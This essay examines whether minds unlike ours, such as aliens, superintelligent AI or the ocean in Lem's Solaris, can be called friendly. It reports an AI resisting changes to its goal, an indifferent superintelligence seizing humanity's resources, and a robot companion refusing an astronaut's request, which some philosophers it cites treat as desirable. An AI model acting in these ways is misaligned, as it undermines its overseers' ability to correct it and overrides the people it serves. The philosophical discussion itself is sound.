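# Judging Whether Minds Unlike Ours Are Friendly

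## The question and the terms it needs

The question of whether a mind very unlike ours can be friendly, and whether anyone could find out, spans philosophy, science fiction and artificial intelligence (AI). The values and goals of such a mind did not arise from anything like human psychology. Examples might include an intelligent species from another planet, the planet-wide ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), or an AI far more capable than the people who built it. Humans developed the words "friendly" and "hostile" to describe each other and the few animals that live with them. It is unclear what would make either word true of any other kind of mind, or what evidence could support using it.

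Two cases show why friendliness can be hard to judge. In the first, a traveller falls ill in a village where she knows nobody, and a stranger brings her a pot of soup. In the second, an intelligence of unknown kind shares a planet with human settlers. Over thirty years it removes from the air a gas that had been shortening their lives, and the settlers have established that no natural process removed it. The cleaner air does far more good than the soup, yet the traveller can call the stranger friendly with some confidence, while the settlers cannot say the same of the intelligence.

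### What the traveller already knows

The traveller judges quickly because she and the stranger are built alike; most obviously, both get hungry. Treating people well requires some understanding of what they would count as being well. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that humans have this understanding almost automatically because they all dislike pain, cold, hunger and exclusion. He adds that none of this is obvious to a machine. The stranger knows that soup helps because it helps him, and the traveller is aware that he knows this.

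She also knows that he gave something up when he gave her the soup. Giving food to strangers is a peculiarly human habit that starts early. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) had an adult fumble pieces of fruit onto a tray and then reach for them without success. Of 24 infants aged 19 months, 14 picked up some fruit and handed it over. When the adult threw the fruit down on purpose and did not reach for it, only one of 24 did so. The team then asked parents to bring in other infants just before a meal, and 9 of 24 still gave fruit to the reaching adult, compared with none in the comparison group. Chimpanzees will pass a human a dropped sponge, but researchers have not documented them handing over a dropped banana. So what a gift of food means depends on facts about humans in particular.

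Upbringing plays a part too. Infants with siblings gave more often, as did those whose parents came from cultures that value connectedness, though Barragan and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small. But approval of such acts varies surprisingly little across societies. Oliver Scott Curry and two fellow anthropologists searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for cooperative acts such as helping kin, returning favours and dividing things fairly. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the records described these acts in uniformly positive terms.

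The traveller can also look at the stranger's face. *Can I Trust This Person?* (Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people judge character from a face within about a tenth of a second and largely agree about who looks trustworthy. That agreement doesn't make the judgements accurate, and they influence decisions even when better cues are available. Still, the traveller has long practice at checking such impressions against what people go on to do.

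The settlers have none of this. They do not know whether the intelligence needs anything, whether it gave anything up to clean the air, or whether it has noticed that humans breathe. The change could be a gift, but it could equally be a by-product of something like digestion, or the first stage of a project that will remove the oxygen next. Nobody thinks microbes were being kind when they filled Earth's air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, even though everything that now breathes oxygen still benefits.

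The traveller may be wrong. The soup might be poisoned, or she might be charged for it. But she knows the possible bad explanations, roughly how common each is, and which signs would reveal it. The settlers don't even know what the possible explanations are.

### Minds, goals and values

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which lets them compare cells, brains and artificial systems. A mind, in this broad sense, is a system with a good deal of that capacity, whether or not it is conscious.

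An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Solé and colleagues define agency more narrowly, as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment so as to keep itself going as an organised whole. Let *V* be the system's distance from breakdown at a given moment, π the rule it uses to choose actions, and *J*(π) the expected total of *V* over a period of time. Agency is then |∂*J*/∂π|, or how much the system's own choices matter to its continued existence. A bacterium scores high on this measure, while a program that its owners can pause, copy and restart scores low, however clever it is. The broader definition is more useful for judging friendliness, because a system with no stake in its own survival can still pursue goals that help or harm people.

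A mind pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People file because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The distinction matters to the settlers because they can expect more help if human health is among the intelligence's final goals, but if clean air is only a means to another goal, the help will stop once clean air is no longer useful.

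A mind's values are the standards it uses to rank outcomes and actions, whether or not it can state them. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and argues that most human values are implicit. Someone buying a kettle weighs price, safety, looks and other things, but could not write down how much each one counts. So a mind's values may be hard to learn even when it willingly answers questions about them.

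Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The definition sets no limit on what such a mind might want.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of explaining a non-human thing by human motives or feelings without evidence that it has them. Even simple shapes can trigger it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One explanation is that the habit evolved because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. Another is that people use their own mental life as a model because it is the one most readily available to them. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about pulp magazine covers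 on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether an insect would. A psychological description of a non-human mind is not anthropomorphic if there is evidence for it, and Freire and colleagues allow that some such descriptions may be right.

A language model, a kind of artificial system that people already deal with daily, starts as a neural network, which is a mesh of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. Engineers call the strengths of these connections weights. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of mostly human text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the fragment that came next. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out, developers then fine-tune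 the model on chosen examples and afterwards use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, as with a mathematical answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so there is no untouched, neutral core behind a removable filter. Software that lets the model use tools and feeds the results back to it turns it into an agent in the loose sense.

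### Five ways to be far from human

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) finds that writers use "alien" for several different properties. Some use it for unfamiliar capabilities, some for divergent goals, and some for ideas that humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. For judging friendliness, it helps to consider five ways a mind can be alien separately, rather than treat alienness as a single scale: origin, capability, motives, concepts and experience.

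A language model is remote from us in origin, since it had no ancestors, body or childhood. Its capabilities are also unlike ours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because leading systems in early 2026 matched experts on graduate-level science questions but still failed at some basic tasks. A person who could answer those questions would be able to do the basic tasks too, so we can misjudge a model's abilities if we rely on our experience with people.

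Bostrom illustrates motives remote from human ones with an imagined AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The goal is easy to understand, but it is strange that anything would want it and want nothing else.

A model can produce human-like results through mechanisms that are nothing like human ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives the example of small language models that do clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. Children do the same arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two, by counting round the dial. Researchers could work out what those models were doing, but Pierucci and colleagues raise the stronger possibility that a model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They argue formally that the possible properties of an idealised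 system's internal states outnumber all the finite descriptions anyone could write. This shows that there is room for such distinctions, though they acknowledge that whether any trained model uses one is an empirical question.

A mind's experience is what it is like, if it is like anything, to be that mind. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each species' own senses and capacities for action determine what stands out to it in the world. A bat that navigates by echo presumably perceives things that no human ever has. People disagree about whether an AI has any experience at all.

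A mind can be unlike ours in some of these respects but not in others. The bat is a fellow mammal that wants food, safety and living offspring, so its motives are familiar even if its experience is not. Bostrom expects an evolved extraterrestrial to have some familiar motives too. Its origin would be very remote from ours, but it would probably care about food and injury, and it might resent free-riders if it came from a social species. He also considers a detailed software copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the person it came from. A human can also have an unfamiliar motive. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who is normal except that he does not mind any suffering that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man is human in origin, concepts and experience, but hardly anybody can understand this one motive.

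Whether a mind is friendly depends mostly on its motives. Observers tend to learn about its origin and capabilities first, and neither reliably shows what it wants.

### The space of possible minds

Several writers have tried to picture all this variety at once. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length. Sloman wanted to drop the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed classifying systems, from thermostats upward, by what they can and cannot do, and expected to find many boundaries: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy." In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

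On such a map all of humanity is a small cluster. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people judge them against other people. An anatomist examining their brains might be unable to tell whose was whose. Yudkowsky warned against generalizing about all possible minds because there are so many. Descriptions of a trillion bits or fewer could specify roughly 2 to the power of a trillion minds. Each is a chance for a claim that all minds do some particular thing to be false, and for a claim that at least one does it to be true.

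The argument counts against the claims that every intelligent mind must be kind and that every alien one must be hostile. It gives little indication of which minds people will meet, since it counts descriptions without assigning a likelihood to any of them. When Solé and colleagues place real systems on maps of this sort, they find clusters separated by large gaps, which they attribute to the accidents of evolution, physical limits and the habits of designers. Present-day artificial systems, for instance, cluster in a region of high computing power and low agency, in the narrow sense of self-maintenance. Distance on a map also depends on the choice of axes. Arendt and Hill are close together on a map of brain anatomy, but a map for choosing a dinner guest would need different axes.

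### The aliens people imagine

People have imagined very little of this large space. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025), an astronomer's survey of the subject from antiquity onwards, concludes that almost all imagined aliens copy earthly life, culture and psychology. The Greek gods looked and quarrelled like Greeks. In 1835 a New York newspaper, *The Sun*, hoaxed its readers with reports of furry, bat-winged humans on the Moon, and an illustrator in Naples gave the lunar landscape a volcano much like Vesuvius. H. G. Wells's Martians wage a colonial war. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi each believed that they had picked up radio signals from Mars, at frequencies that cannot get through the Earth's upper atmosphere.

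The settlers could learn from Percival Lowell's mistake. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw a network of lines on Mars, and a mistranslation turned his "channels" into "canals". Lowell mapped them for years, took them for a vast irrigation system and wrote three books on the subject. He saw marks on the planet's surface and inferred a civilisation that wanted water and dug for it, as people would. Spacecraft showed conclusively in the 1960s that the lines were an optical illusion.

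Djorgovski suspects the cause lies deep, in minds that have only ever had the Earth to learn from. His evidence does not quite support that conclusion. It is a collection of examples, many from film and pulp fiction, where familiar aliens sell, and he compares the appeal of *Star Wars* to that of fast food. He also names exceptions. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, an alien craft crosses the solar system and ignores every human attempt to make contact. In *Roadside Picnic*, by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, visitors leave behind debris that humans pick over as ants would the crumbs of a picnic. Lem belongs on the list too. These writers make their aliens strange largely by withholding the aliens' reasons, which suggests that people can conceive of a mind they do not understand but have much more trouble saying what it might want.

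### Three questions in one

The settlers who ask whether the intelligence is friendly are asking three things. First, they need to know what "friendly" means, and whether it is enough that the air improves or the intelligence must also care about the people breathing it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) made "Friendly", with a capital F, a technical term for an AI whose actions benefit humanity, but ordinary speakers often mean something warmer. Second, they need to know whether they could observe anything that would show the word applies, since a caring intelligence and an indifferent one might have cleaned the air in exactly the same way. Third, they need to know whose standard decides, because the intelligence might care about the settlers a great deal and still believe they would be better off if there were half as many of them.

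## What it means to call a mind friendly

One settler calls the intelligence friendly because the air is cleaner. Another says it isn't, because it may not know that the settlers exist. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is friendly, because they are using the word in different senses. Writers on non-human minds use it in at least five senses: beneficial effect, reliable benefit, goodwill, shared values and mutual friendship.

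### Beneficial effect

A mind is friendly in the sense of beneficial effect if what it does turns out well for humans. It doesn't need to have a human-like psychology or know that humans exist. Rain that ends a drought also meets this standard, though it isn't a mind. The settlers' intelligence has been friendly in this sense for thirty years.

In 2009, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the wiki of the online reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, used this sense, defining a Friendly AI as one with a positive rather than a negative effect on humanity. On the article's talk page, a contributor who signed as Anonym objected that the definition should also require the AI's design to have made the good effects very likely. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, restored the original wording. He held that nobody can get a good outcome by luck, but that this was a conclusion to reach later,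 not part of the definition.

Anonym answered with an imaginary machine that starts by flipping a fair coin. On heads it destroys humanity, and on tails it solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture. Either way it then destroys itself. If the coin lands tails, the machine's only effect is a proof, so it counts as Friendly under a definition based on effects. Anonym thought the word was not worth having if it covered such a machine. Nesov replied that people should judge a system as a whole, by what they expect of it, because what will actually happen is not a property of the system. By that standard the machine was bad before the flip, and Nesov said "positive effect" had only been a simplification. Anonym took this as a concession, and Nesov invited a better wording.

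By the end, neither Nesov nor Anonym was defending a test based on effect alone, but they replaced it with different tests. Nesov called the machine "on the net bad," which implies weighing the possible outcomes against each other. If the gain on tails is *g* and the loss on heads is *L*, the expected value is (*g* − *L*)/2, which is hugely negative when *g* is one proof and *L* is everyone's death. Anonym asked for a very high probability of benefit, and here the probability is one half. Suppose the prize on tails were an end to all disease and war. Someone might then judge that *g* exceeds *L*, and the machine would pass the expected-value test despite a one-half chance of killing everyone. Anonym's test would still reject it, which fits ordinary usage better, since we wouldn't call a host friendly for playing Russian roulette with a guest, however large the prize.

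A judgment based on effects also comes too late to be useful. The settlers want to know whether to build a second town, but they can't learn how the intelligence will affect that town until people are living there. The coin-flip machine is a worse case, because if the coin lands heads, nobody is left to judge whether the machine was friendly.

### Reliable benefit and Friendly AI

A mind is friendly in the sense of reliable benefit if something lasting in its makeup would lead it to benefit humans across many situations, including ones it has not yet encountered. This is a fact about the mind and doesn't depend on what onlookers know. If a machine flipped a coin and hurt people only on heads, onlookers would be right to keep away, even if the coin secretly had tails on both sides and the machine would never hurt them.

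Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI", for an AI whose actions benefit humanity, mostly has this sense. The definition in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) also includes "benevolent" and "nice", which sound like descriptions of a motive. However, *Creating Friendly AI* explains that the term refers to outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and does not imply any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. The LessWrong article adds that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate, fun to spend time with or even sentient. One contributor warned that confusing "unFriendly" with the ordinary word "unfriendly" was the kind of mistake that could lead to human extinction.

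Both of the 2001 texts warn against reasoning about such a mind from human nature. People have only ever dealt with other people, so film-makers make hostile AIs hostile in human ways, such as having them justify themselves to the hero. *What is Friendly AI?* argues that reactions that seem natural to people depend on elaborate machinery that took millions of years to evolve and will not appear in source code unless someone puts it there. Decency also depends on such machinery. Someone who expects an AI to rebel will therefore guard against the wrong fault, while expecting it to be kind will lead people to skip the work of making it so. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that programmers design piece by piece, so the warning applies less directly to one trained on human writing.

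Yudkowsky did expect one fault that could easily look like rebellion. Suppose an AI in a car factory has the single fixed goal of painting cars green, and the managers decide they want red cars. The AI predicts that if they change its goal, it will paint cars red. That would be a failure by its present goal, so it resists the change, though it has no pride or grudge. Yudkowsky's remedy was to build an AI that treats its goals as fallible information about what people want, which gives it a reason to accept corrections.

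An AI does not need human motives to benefit people reliably, but it may need to know a good deal about them. Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic's story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI exterminates humanity while turning the whole Solar System into computing hardware. He points out that the story works only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make that judgement and acted on that understanding, its designers might not need to foresee and forbid every disaster. However, understanding the judgement does not guarantee that the AI would act on it.

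According to a note on the LessWrong article, researchers no longer use the term "friendly AI", and "AI alignment" replaced it from around 2015. The two ideas are close. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, call a machine "human-friendly" if its goals are reliably aligned with human values. Unlike "friendly", "alignment" does not suggest warmth, but it leaves open whose values the machine's goals should match.

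### Goodwill, hostility and indifference

A mind has goodwill if it cares about humans for their own sake. Their well-being must be among its final goals, so that it would keep helping people who could do nothing for it in return. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes giving an AI this goal by instructing it to love humanity, by which he means the love between close friends together with compassion for anyone in need. He cites psychological research in which people found it "very contradictory" to say that a couple loved each other when one had no investment in the other's well-being.

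Caring about people is different from wanting something that people produce. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its final goal came from human happiness, but it has no goodwill towards anyone.

To have goodwill, a mind must be able to represent humans as beings whose lives can go well or badly. Whether it must also have feelings depends on what caring is. In one theory Prinzing discusses, loving someone means taking on their interests as your own, which a mind without feelings might be able to do. In another, love is an emotion. Prinzing sees no reason to doubt that an AI could have emotions, but a mind very different from ours might have none, or have quite different ones.

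Goodwill does not guarantee good results. Prinzing mentions a religious zealot who forcibly converts people, sincerely believing it is good for them. A mind might also care about people a little but about something else much more, and sacrifice them for it with some regret.

Hostility is the opposite of goodwill. A hostile mind wants humans to fare badly, and would go to some trouble to bring that about even if it gained nothing else. If *w* is the weight a mind gives to human well-being for its own sake, *w* is positive for goodwill, negative for hostility and zero for indifference.

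An indifferent mind can be just as deadly as a hostile one. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) quote Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that an AI neither loves nor hates you, but can use your atoms for something else. They argue that more resources help with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would want the resources that people live on. It would also realise that people would object to losing them, and would treat those people as a threat to its plans. So an indifferent mind could attack humans deliberately and with great skill. It would have no grievance, and an apology or a gift would be useless unless it changed what the mind stood to gain or lose by attacking. In an exchange reprinted by the economist Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky makes the same point about a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It hates no one, but every living person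 is material it could have used. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Some systems do not fit any of these labels. An earlier version of the LessWrong article called any general AI that was not Friendly "Unfriendly", but its last full version lists exceptions. Some AIs may be too weak for the labels to apply. An "oracle", which only answers questions, might not push the world strongly towards good or harm, or its effect might depend on how its operators use it. The article calls an AI "Proto-Friendly" if it is dangerous now but is changing itself in ways that will eventually make it Friendly. That possibility matters to the settlers, because an intelligence that is still learning what humans are might deserve a different verdict in another thirty years.

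### Shared values and coherent extrapolated volition

A mind shares human values if it ranks outcomes as humans do, or as they would on reflection. Its standards have to match human ones, but the processes that apply them can be entirely unlike those in a human brain.

A mind that shared humans' present values would not be reassuring. Price and Vold observe that people are "far from reliably human-friendly" and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. A superintelligence that copied these traits might favour one group of humans over the rest, or put itself first as people often do. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that if the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines with Greek values as their final goal, the machines would presumably have preserved slavery. People today would call that a tragedy, and they have no good reason to think that moral progress is now complete.

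In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky tried to define "on reflection". He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together.

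The clause about knowing more covers cases like Fred's boxes. The one about thinking faster covers a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week of thought. To illustrate the clause about being the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred gives a respectable reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Without the hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what people, being human, wish they were. He includes growing up together because people improve partly through one another, which a forecast of each person alone in a padded cell would miss.

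The procedure then looks for agreement among all these extrapolated wishes. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where the forecast is too uncertain, the AI leaves the options open. Forbidding something also takes less agreement than commanding it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with them. The procedure also follows people's wishes about which of their desires should count, and it can rewrite itself if they would want that.

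Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons for a procedure of this kind. A superintelligence with almost any simple goal would take what humans need, so its goals must include what humans value. But it would be a mistake for its makers to fix their present values in it permanently, just as it would have been for the ancient Greeks to fix theirs. An algorithm that works out what people would value if they were wiser could avoid both dangers, though Muehlhauser and Bostrom say only that this "may be a productive solution".

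Boyles and Joaquin (2020), in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, respond to Muehlhauser and Bostrom that superintelligent AIs, if they ever arise, will not be that friendly. As a forecast, this could be correct without undermining the definition, since a standard can be right even if nothing ever meets it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom can also reply that they never predicted success. They argue that people may be able to influence the goals of machines they build, and that this is worth attempting because the alternative is so dangerous.

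One of the two difficulties Prinzing raises for the procedure is the amount of computation it requires. The AI would have to model each of eight billion people, improve each model's knowledge and character, simulate how they would influence one another, and check the results with the real people. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence could make a sensible guess, since people on reflection would surely prefer a future of rich and happy lives to one in which everybody sits on a stool in a dark room, in pain. Prinzing accepts this but wants far more precision when so much is at stake. His objection counts against using extrapolated volition as a working instruction, and the settlers could hardly use it as a test either, but the objection does not show that the definition is wrong.

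The other difficulty is that people might still disagree after all this improvement. Prinzing doubts that neo-Nazis and social justice activists, or hermits and hedge fund managers, would converge on much beyond food, shelter and company. The best reply draws on an example from Yudkowsky's earlier book, in which two parties on an imaginary planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so their quarrel would end if they learned which side was safer. Knowing more would settle some real disputes in the same way, but the procedure would do little about the rest. That limits the good a superintelligence could do, but it also prevents one faction from using the superintelligence to rule the others.

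A harder objection, which Prinzing quotes from Bostrom, is that humanity's wishes might be bad even after they are refined. Moral goodness could be rare in human nature, and refining them might leave "toxic sludge". An AI that served such wishes would meet the definition of friendly but still be terrible. One alternative is to have the AI discover what is morally right and do that. Prinzing replies that the AI would probably have to learn its moral concepts from human discussion, so it could pick up human faults that way too.

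### Mutual friendship

In a mutual friendship, each side wishes the other well and both know it. This is close to Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and admiration for the other's excellence. He thought the last kind was the best because each friend loves the other for who they are. Scholars disagree about how much goodwill the other two kinds involve. A piano teacher might give free lessons to a doctor who lets her jump the queue, and they might be fond of each other, but the friendship could well end if the favours stopped.

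This sense of "friendly" assumes more about each side's psychology than the others do, because each has to recognise the other as someone who can have goodwill and understand when it is being offered. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, warns that people might build a "friendly AI" that has no idea what "friend" means and has nothing in common with them on which to base a friendship. The settlers are far from friendship with the intelligence, since they do not know whether it has noticed them.

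Philosophers disagree about how far the requirements for friendship can be relaxed. Fröding and Peterson (2011), in *Animal Ethics Based on Friendship*, asked whether humans and animals could be friends on Aristotle's terms. They held that mutual benefit was a suitable basis for such friendships, a claim that *Friendship and Animals* (2011) rejects as untenable. Many traditional views also require a friend to feel love or something like it, which would exclude a machine without feelings. *Human-AI friendship* (2022) calls this the "appropriate sentimentality criterion" and argues against it.

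Around 2020, the two philosophers who had written about animals gave "friendly AI" a very different meaning from Yudkowsky's. They accepted that AIs of the near future could not return friendship. But café staff are usually friendly without being their customers' friends, and AIs could be friendly in the same way. The philosophers proposed that AIs should imitate enough features of friendship to achieve this, and called it "as-if friendship". One of their examples was CIMON, a robot companion on the International Space Station, which refused to stop playing an astronaut's favourite song and accused him of being mean. They were mainly concerned about the human user, who might get used to ordering a servile machine about and start treating people the same way. They thought a machine that sometimes objects could help its user to behave better.

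An AI could meet this standard and fail Yudkowsky's, since a polite AI could still cause a catastrophe. An AI that reliably benefits humanity could also be very unpleasant to interact with.

### The senses applied to five cases

The table below applies each sense to a guard dog, natural selection, a paperclip-making AI, a kind zookeeper and the coin-flip machine. The dog and the zookeeper have the most familiar psychology. The dog probably has some goodwill, but only towards people it knows, and whether it can be a friend depends on the dispute about animals. For the zookeeper, the animals replace humans in the definitions. Price and Vold worry that superintelligent guardians might give people a comfortable life in a "well-curated moral zoo", and even a very kind keeper can rank a tiger's options differently from the tiger. Natural selection is not a mind and has no goals, although it has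 produced both eyes, which help people, and parasites, which harm them.

| Case | Beneficial effect | Reliable benefit | Goodwill | Shared values | Mutual friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard dog | Yes, for its household | Mostly, though it may bite a harmless visitor | Probably, towards people it knows | A few, such as keeping the household safe | Disputed |
| Natural selection | Mixed | No | No | No | No |
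| Paperclip-making AI | Perhaps at first, while people need paperclips | No | No; it is indifferent | No | No |
| Kind zookeeper, from the animals' side | Yes: food, warmth and medicine | Yes, for as long as the keeper stays | Yes | Only in part; an animal may prefer roaming to safety | Doubtful; the animal may not recognise the goodwill |
| Coin-flip machine | Yes on tails, no on heads | No | No sign of any | No sign of any | No |

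## The ocean in Lem's Solaris

We can judge a guard dog or a coin-flip machine because someone can say what it is and how it behaves. In Lem's *Solaris*, scientists have studied an ocean, the planet's only inhabitant, for generations and still don't know whether it wishes them well or harm, or wishes anything at all.

The first English version of Lem's *Solaris*, published in 1970, was based on a French translation and calls two characters Rheya and Snow. In Polish, and in Bill Johnston's direct translation of 2011, they are Harey and Snaut. The narrator, Kris Kelvin, is a psychologist who arrives at a research station hovering above the planet Solaris. He finds two frightened colleagues, Snaut and Sartorius, and learns that a third, Gibarian, killed himself that morning.

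### The planet and its only inhabitant

Solaris circles two suns, one red and one blue. Astronomers calculated that within 500,000 years the planet should move closer to the red sun by half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and that a million years later the star should swallow it. But observations showed that its orbit is as stable as the Earth's. Rechecking confirmed both results, and for a while people blamed the scientists or their computers. Physicists then found that gravity near the surface varies with certain processes in the ocean, a layer of jelly that is miles thick in places and covers nearly the whole planet. They could find nothing else that might be holding Solaris in its orbit.

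Lem's scientists disagree about what this means. The physicists think the ocean may be more complex than any living thing on Earth. The biologists call it a primitive cell of monstrous size, and a few holdouts say it is a rare geological formation. If agency is a capacity to keep oneself going, as Solé and colleagues define it, the ocean has a great deal of it. But something can be very good at keeping itself from falling into a star without having any attitude towards the people who later come to observe it.

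The ocean also produces enormous structures. Mimoids imitate the shapes of things near them, while symmetriads are so large and intricate that Kelvin says nobody can take one in. *Revisiting Solaris* (Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode, 2021) points out that the catalogue of these forms lists about three hundred that occur fairly regularly, even though Kelvin also says that the ocean rarely repeats itself. The names are misleading too because, as the critic Iamandi observes, words such as "ocean" and "tree-mountain" assume a likeness to something on Earth before anyone has established one.

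Researchers first tried to make contact by lowering electronic instruments into the jelly. The ocean altered the instruments' parts, and the instruments recorded floods of signals that nobody could decode. The same stimulus might produce an impulse that nearly wrecked the equipment, or no response at all. Some mathematicians thought the signals resembled the equations of physics, and decided they were overhearing scraps of an endless monologue about the universe. For two years the ocean reproduced parts of some of the instruments, then it ignored them. It did not react even when a rocket crashed and its nuclear fuel exploded, destroying the jelly for 2,500 metres around. By Kelvin's count, 78 years of research have not produced one indisputable conclusion.

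### The visitors

Shortly before Kelvin arrives, the crew bombard the ocean with X-rays. Eight or nine days later, visitors begin to appear on the station, usually while their hosts are asleep. Kelvin's visitor is Harey, the woman he lived with on Earth. He had walked out on her after a quarrel, although she had hinted that she might kill herself, and she did so by injecting a drug he had left in a drawer. The Harey on the station has the needle mark on her arm and believes she is the woman he knew.

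In some ways the copy is poor. Her dress has a row of red buttons but can't be undone, so it has to be cut off her. When Kelvin shuts her in a room, she tears the door apart by pulling at it, although it opens outwards. In other ways she is better made than a human being. Her torn hands heal within minutes, and a sample of her blood forms again after he destroys it with acid. Under the microscope he sees ordinary cells and molecules, but nothing at the magnification where atoms should appear. He guesses that she is made of neutrinos, particles far smaller than atoms. He has already sent one Harey into space in a rocket, and the next one does not remember it.

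Something similar happened in the early days of exploration, when a pilot named Berton was searching for a lost explorer called Fechner. Berton saw the ocean form a life-size garden that looked like plaster, with beehives. Later he saw a child floating on the waves, its body rising twelve feet above them. It moved methodically, as though someone were trying out what its hands and mouth could do, and half its face was cheerful while the other half was sad. A commission blamed poisonous air for what he had seen, but one member, Messenger, disagreed. He came to suspect that the ocean had taken the images from Fechner's brain, and he called this a kind of "Operation Man".

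The crew finally send the ocean a recording of Kelvin's brain activity on a beam of X-rays. SuperSummary, a study guide, says they send it twice and the visitors stop coming after the second transmission. The guide describes the recording as a request, which suggests that the ocean understood it and complied.

But Sartorius had also built a device that breaks up the visitors' neutrino structure, and Harey asked Snaut to use it on her. Visitors had always returned when their hosts got rid of them by other means, but perhaps they could not return after the device was used. The ocean may also have stopped for reasons of its own, as it did with the instruments. To separate these possibilities, the crew would have had to try the recording and the device each without the other.

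### Six explanations

Characters and critics have proposed several explanations for the visitors. Doubinsky (2022), in *Unspeakable Otherness*, asks whether one of them, Harey, might be a welcome present. She is the person Kelvin most regrets losing, and he comes to love her, which supports this reading. But Kelvin clearly refuses her by firing her into space, and she comes back unchanged. A giver who paid attention to him would presumably have responded to the refusal. Her return does not rule out a gift, however, because a giver that did not know what a refusal was would also send her back.

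Kelvin mocks the idea of punishment, asking Snaut whether he believes in a planet-sized devil that torments scientists for fun. Snaut replies that the ocean at least does not mean to destroy them, since it could have done so far more easily. If the visitors were a punishment, they should correspond to an offence. The crew bombarded the ocean with X-rays shortly before the visitors appeared, but Kelvin was not on the station then and still gets a visitor. His treatment of Harey is a more plausible offence. To test whether the visitors punish guilt, the crew would need to know whether someone with a clear conscience would be left alone, and nobody like that comes to the station.

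Sartorius considers whether the crew are the subjects of an experiment and decides that it would be a very bad one. Human experimenters correct flaws in their methods, but the visitors return unchanged, "down to the last detail". If the visitors changed after each failure, that would be evidence of an experiment. The lack of change is weaker evidence against one than Sartorius thinks, because careful experimenters also repeat a trial unaltered to see whether they get the same result. He also assumes that the ocean regards the loss of a visitor as a failure.

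The ocean might have produced the visitors by reflex. Snaut suggests that it responded to radiation with radiation of its own, which happened to reach some closed-off part of the crew's minds. Kelvin compares the process to a gramophone record going round and round. The crew could test this by repeating the bombardment and seeing whether new visitors arrive eight or nine days later. The result would settle little, because the ocean has never given the same response twice, and an unpredictable reflex is hard to distinguish from a choice.

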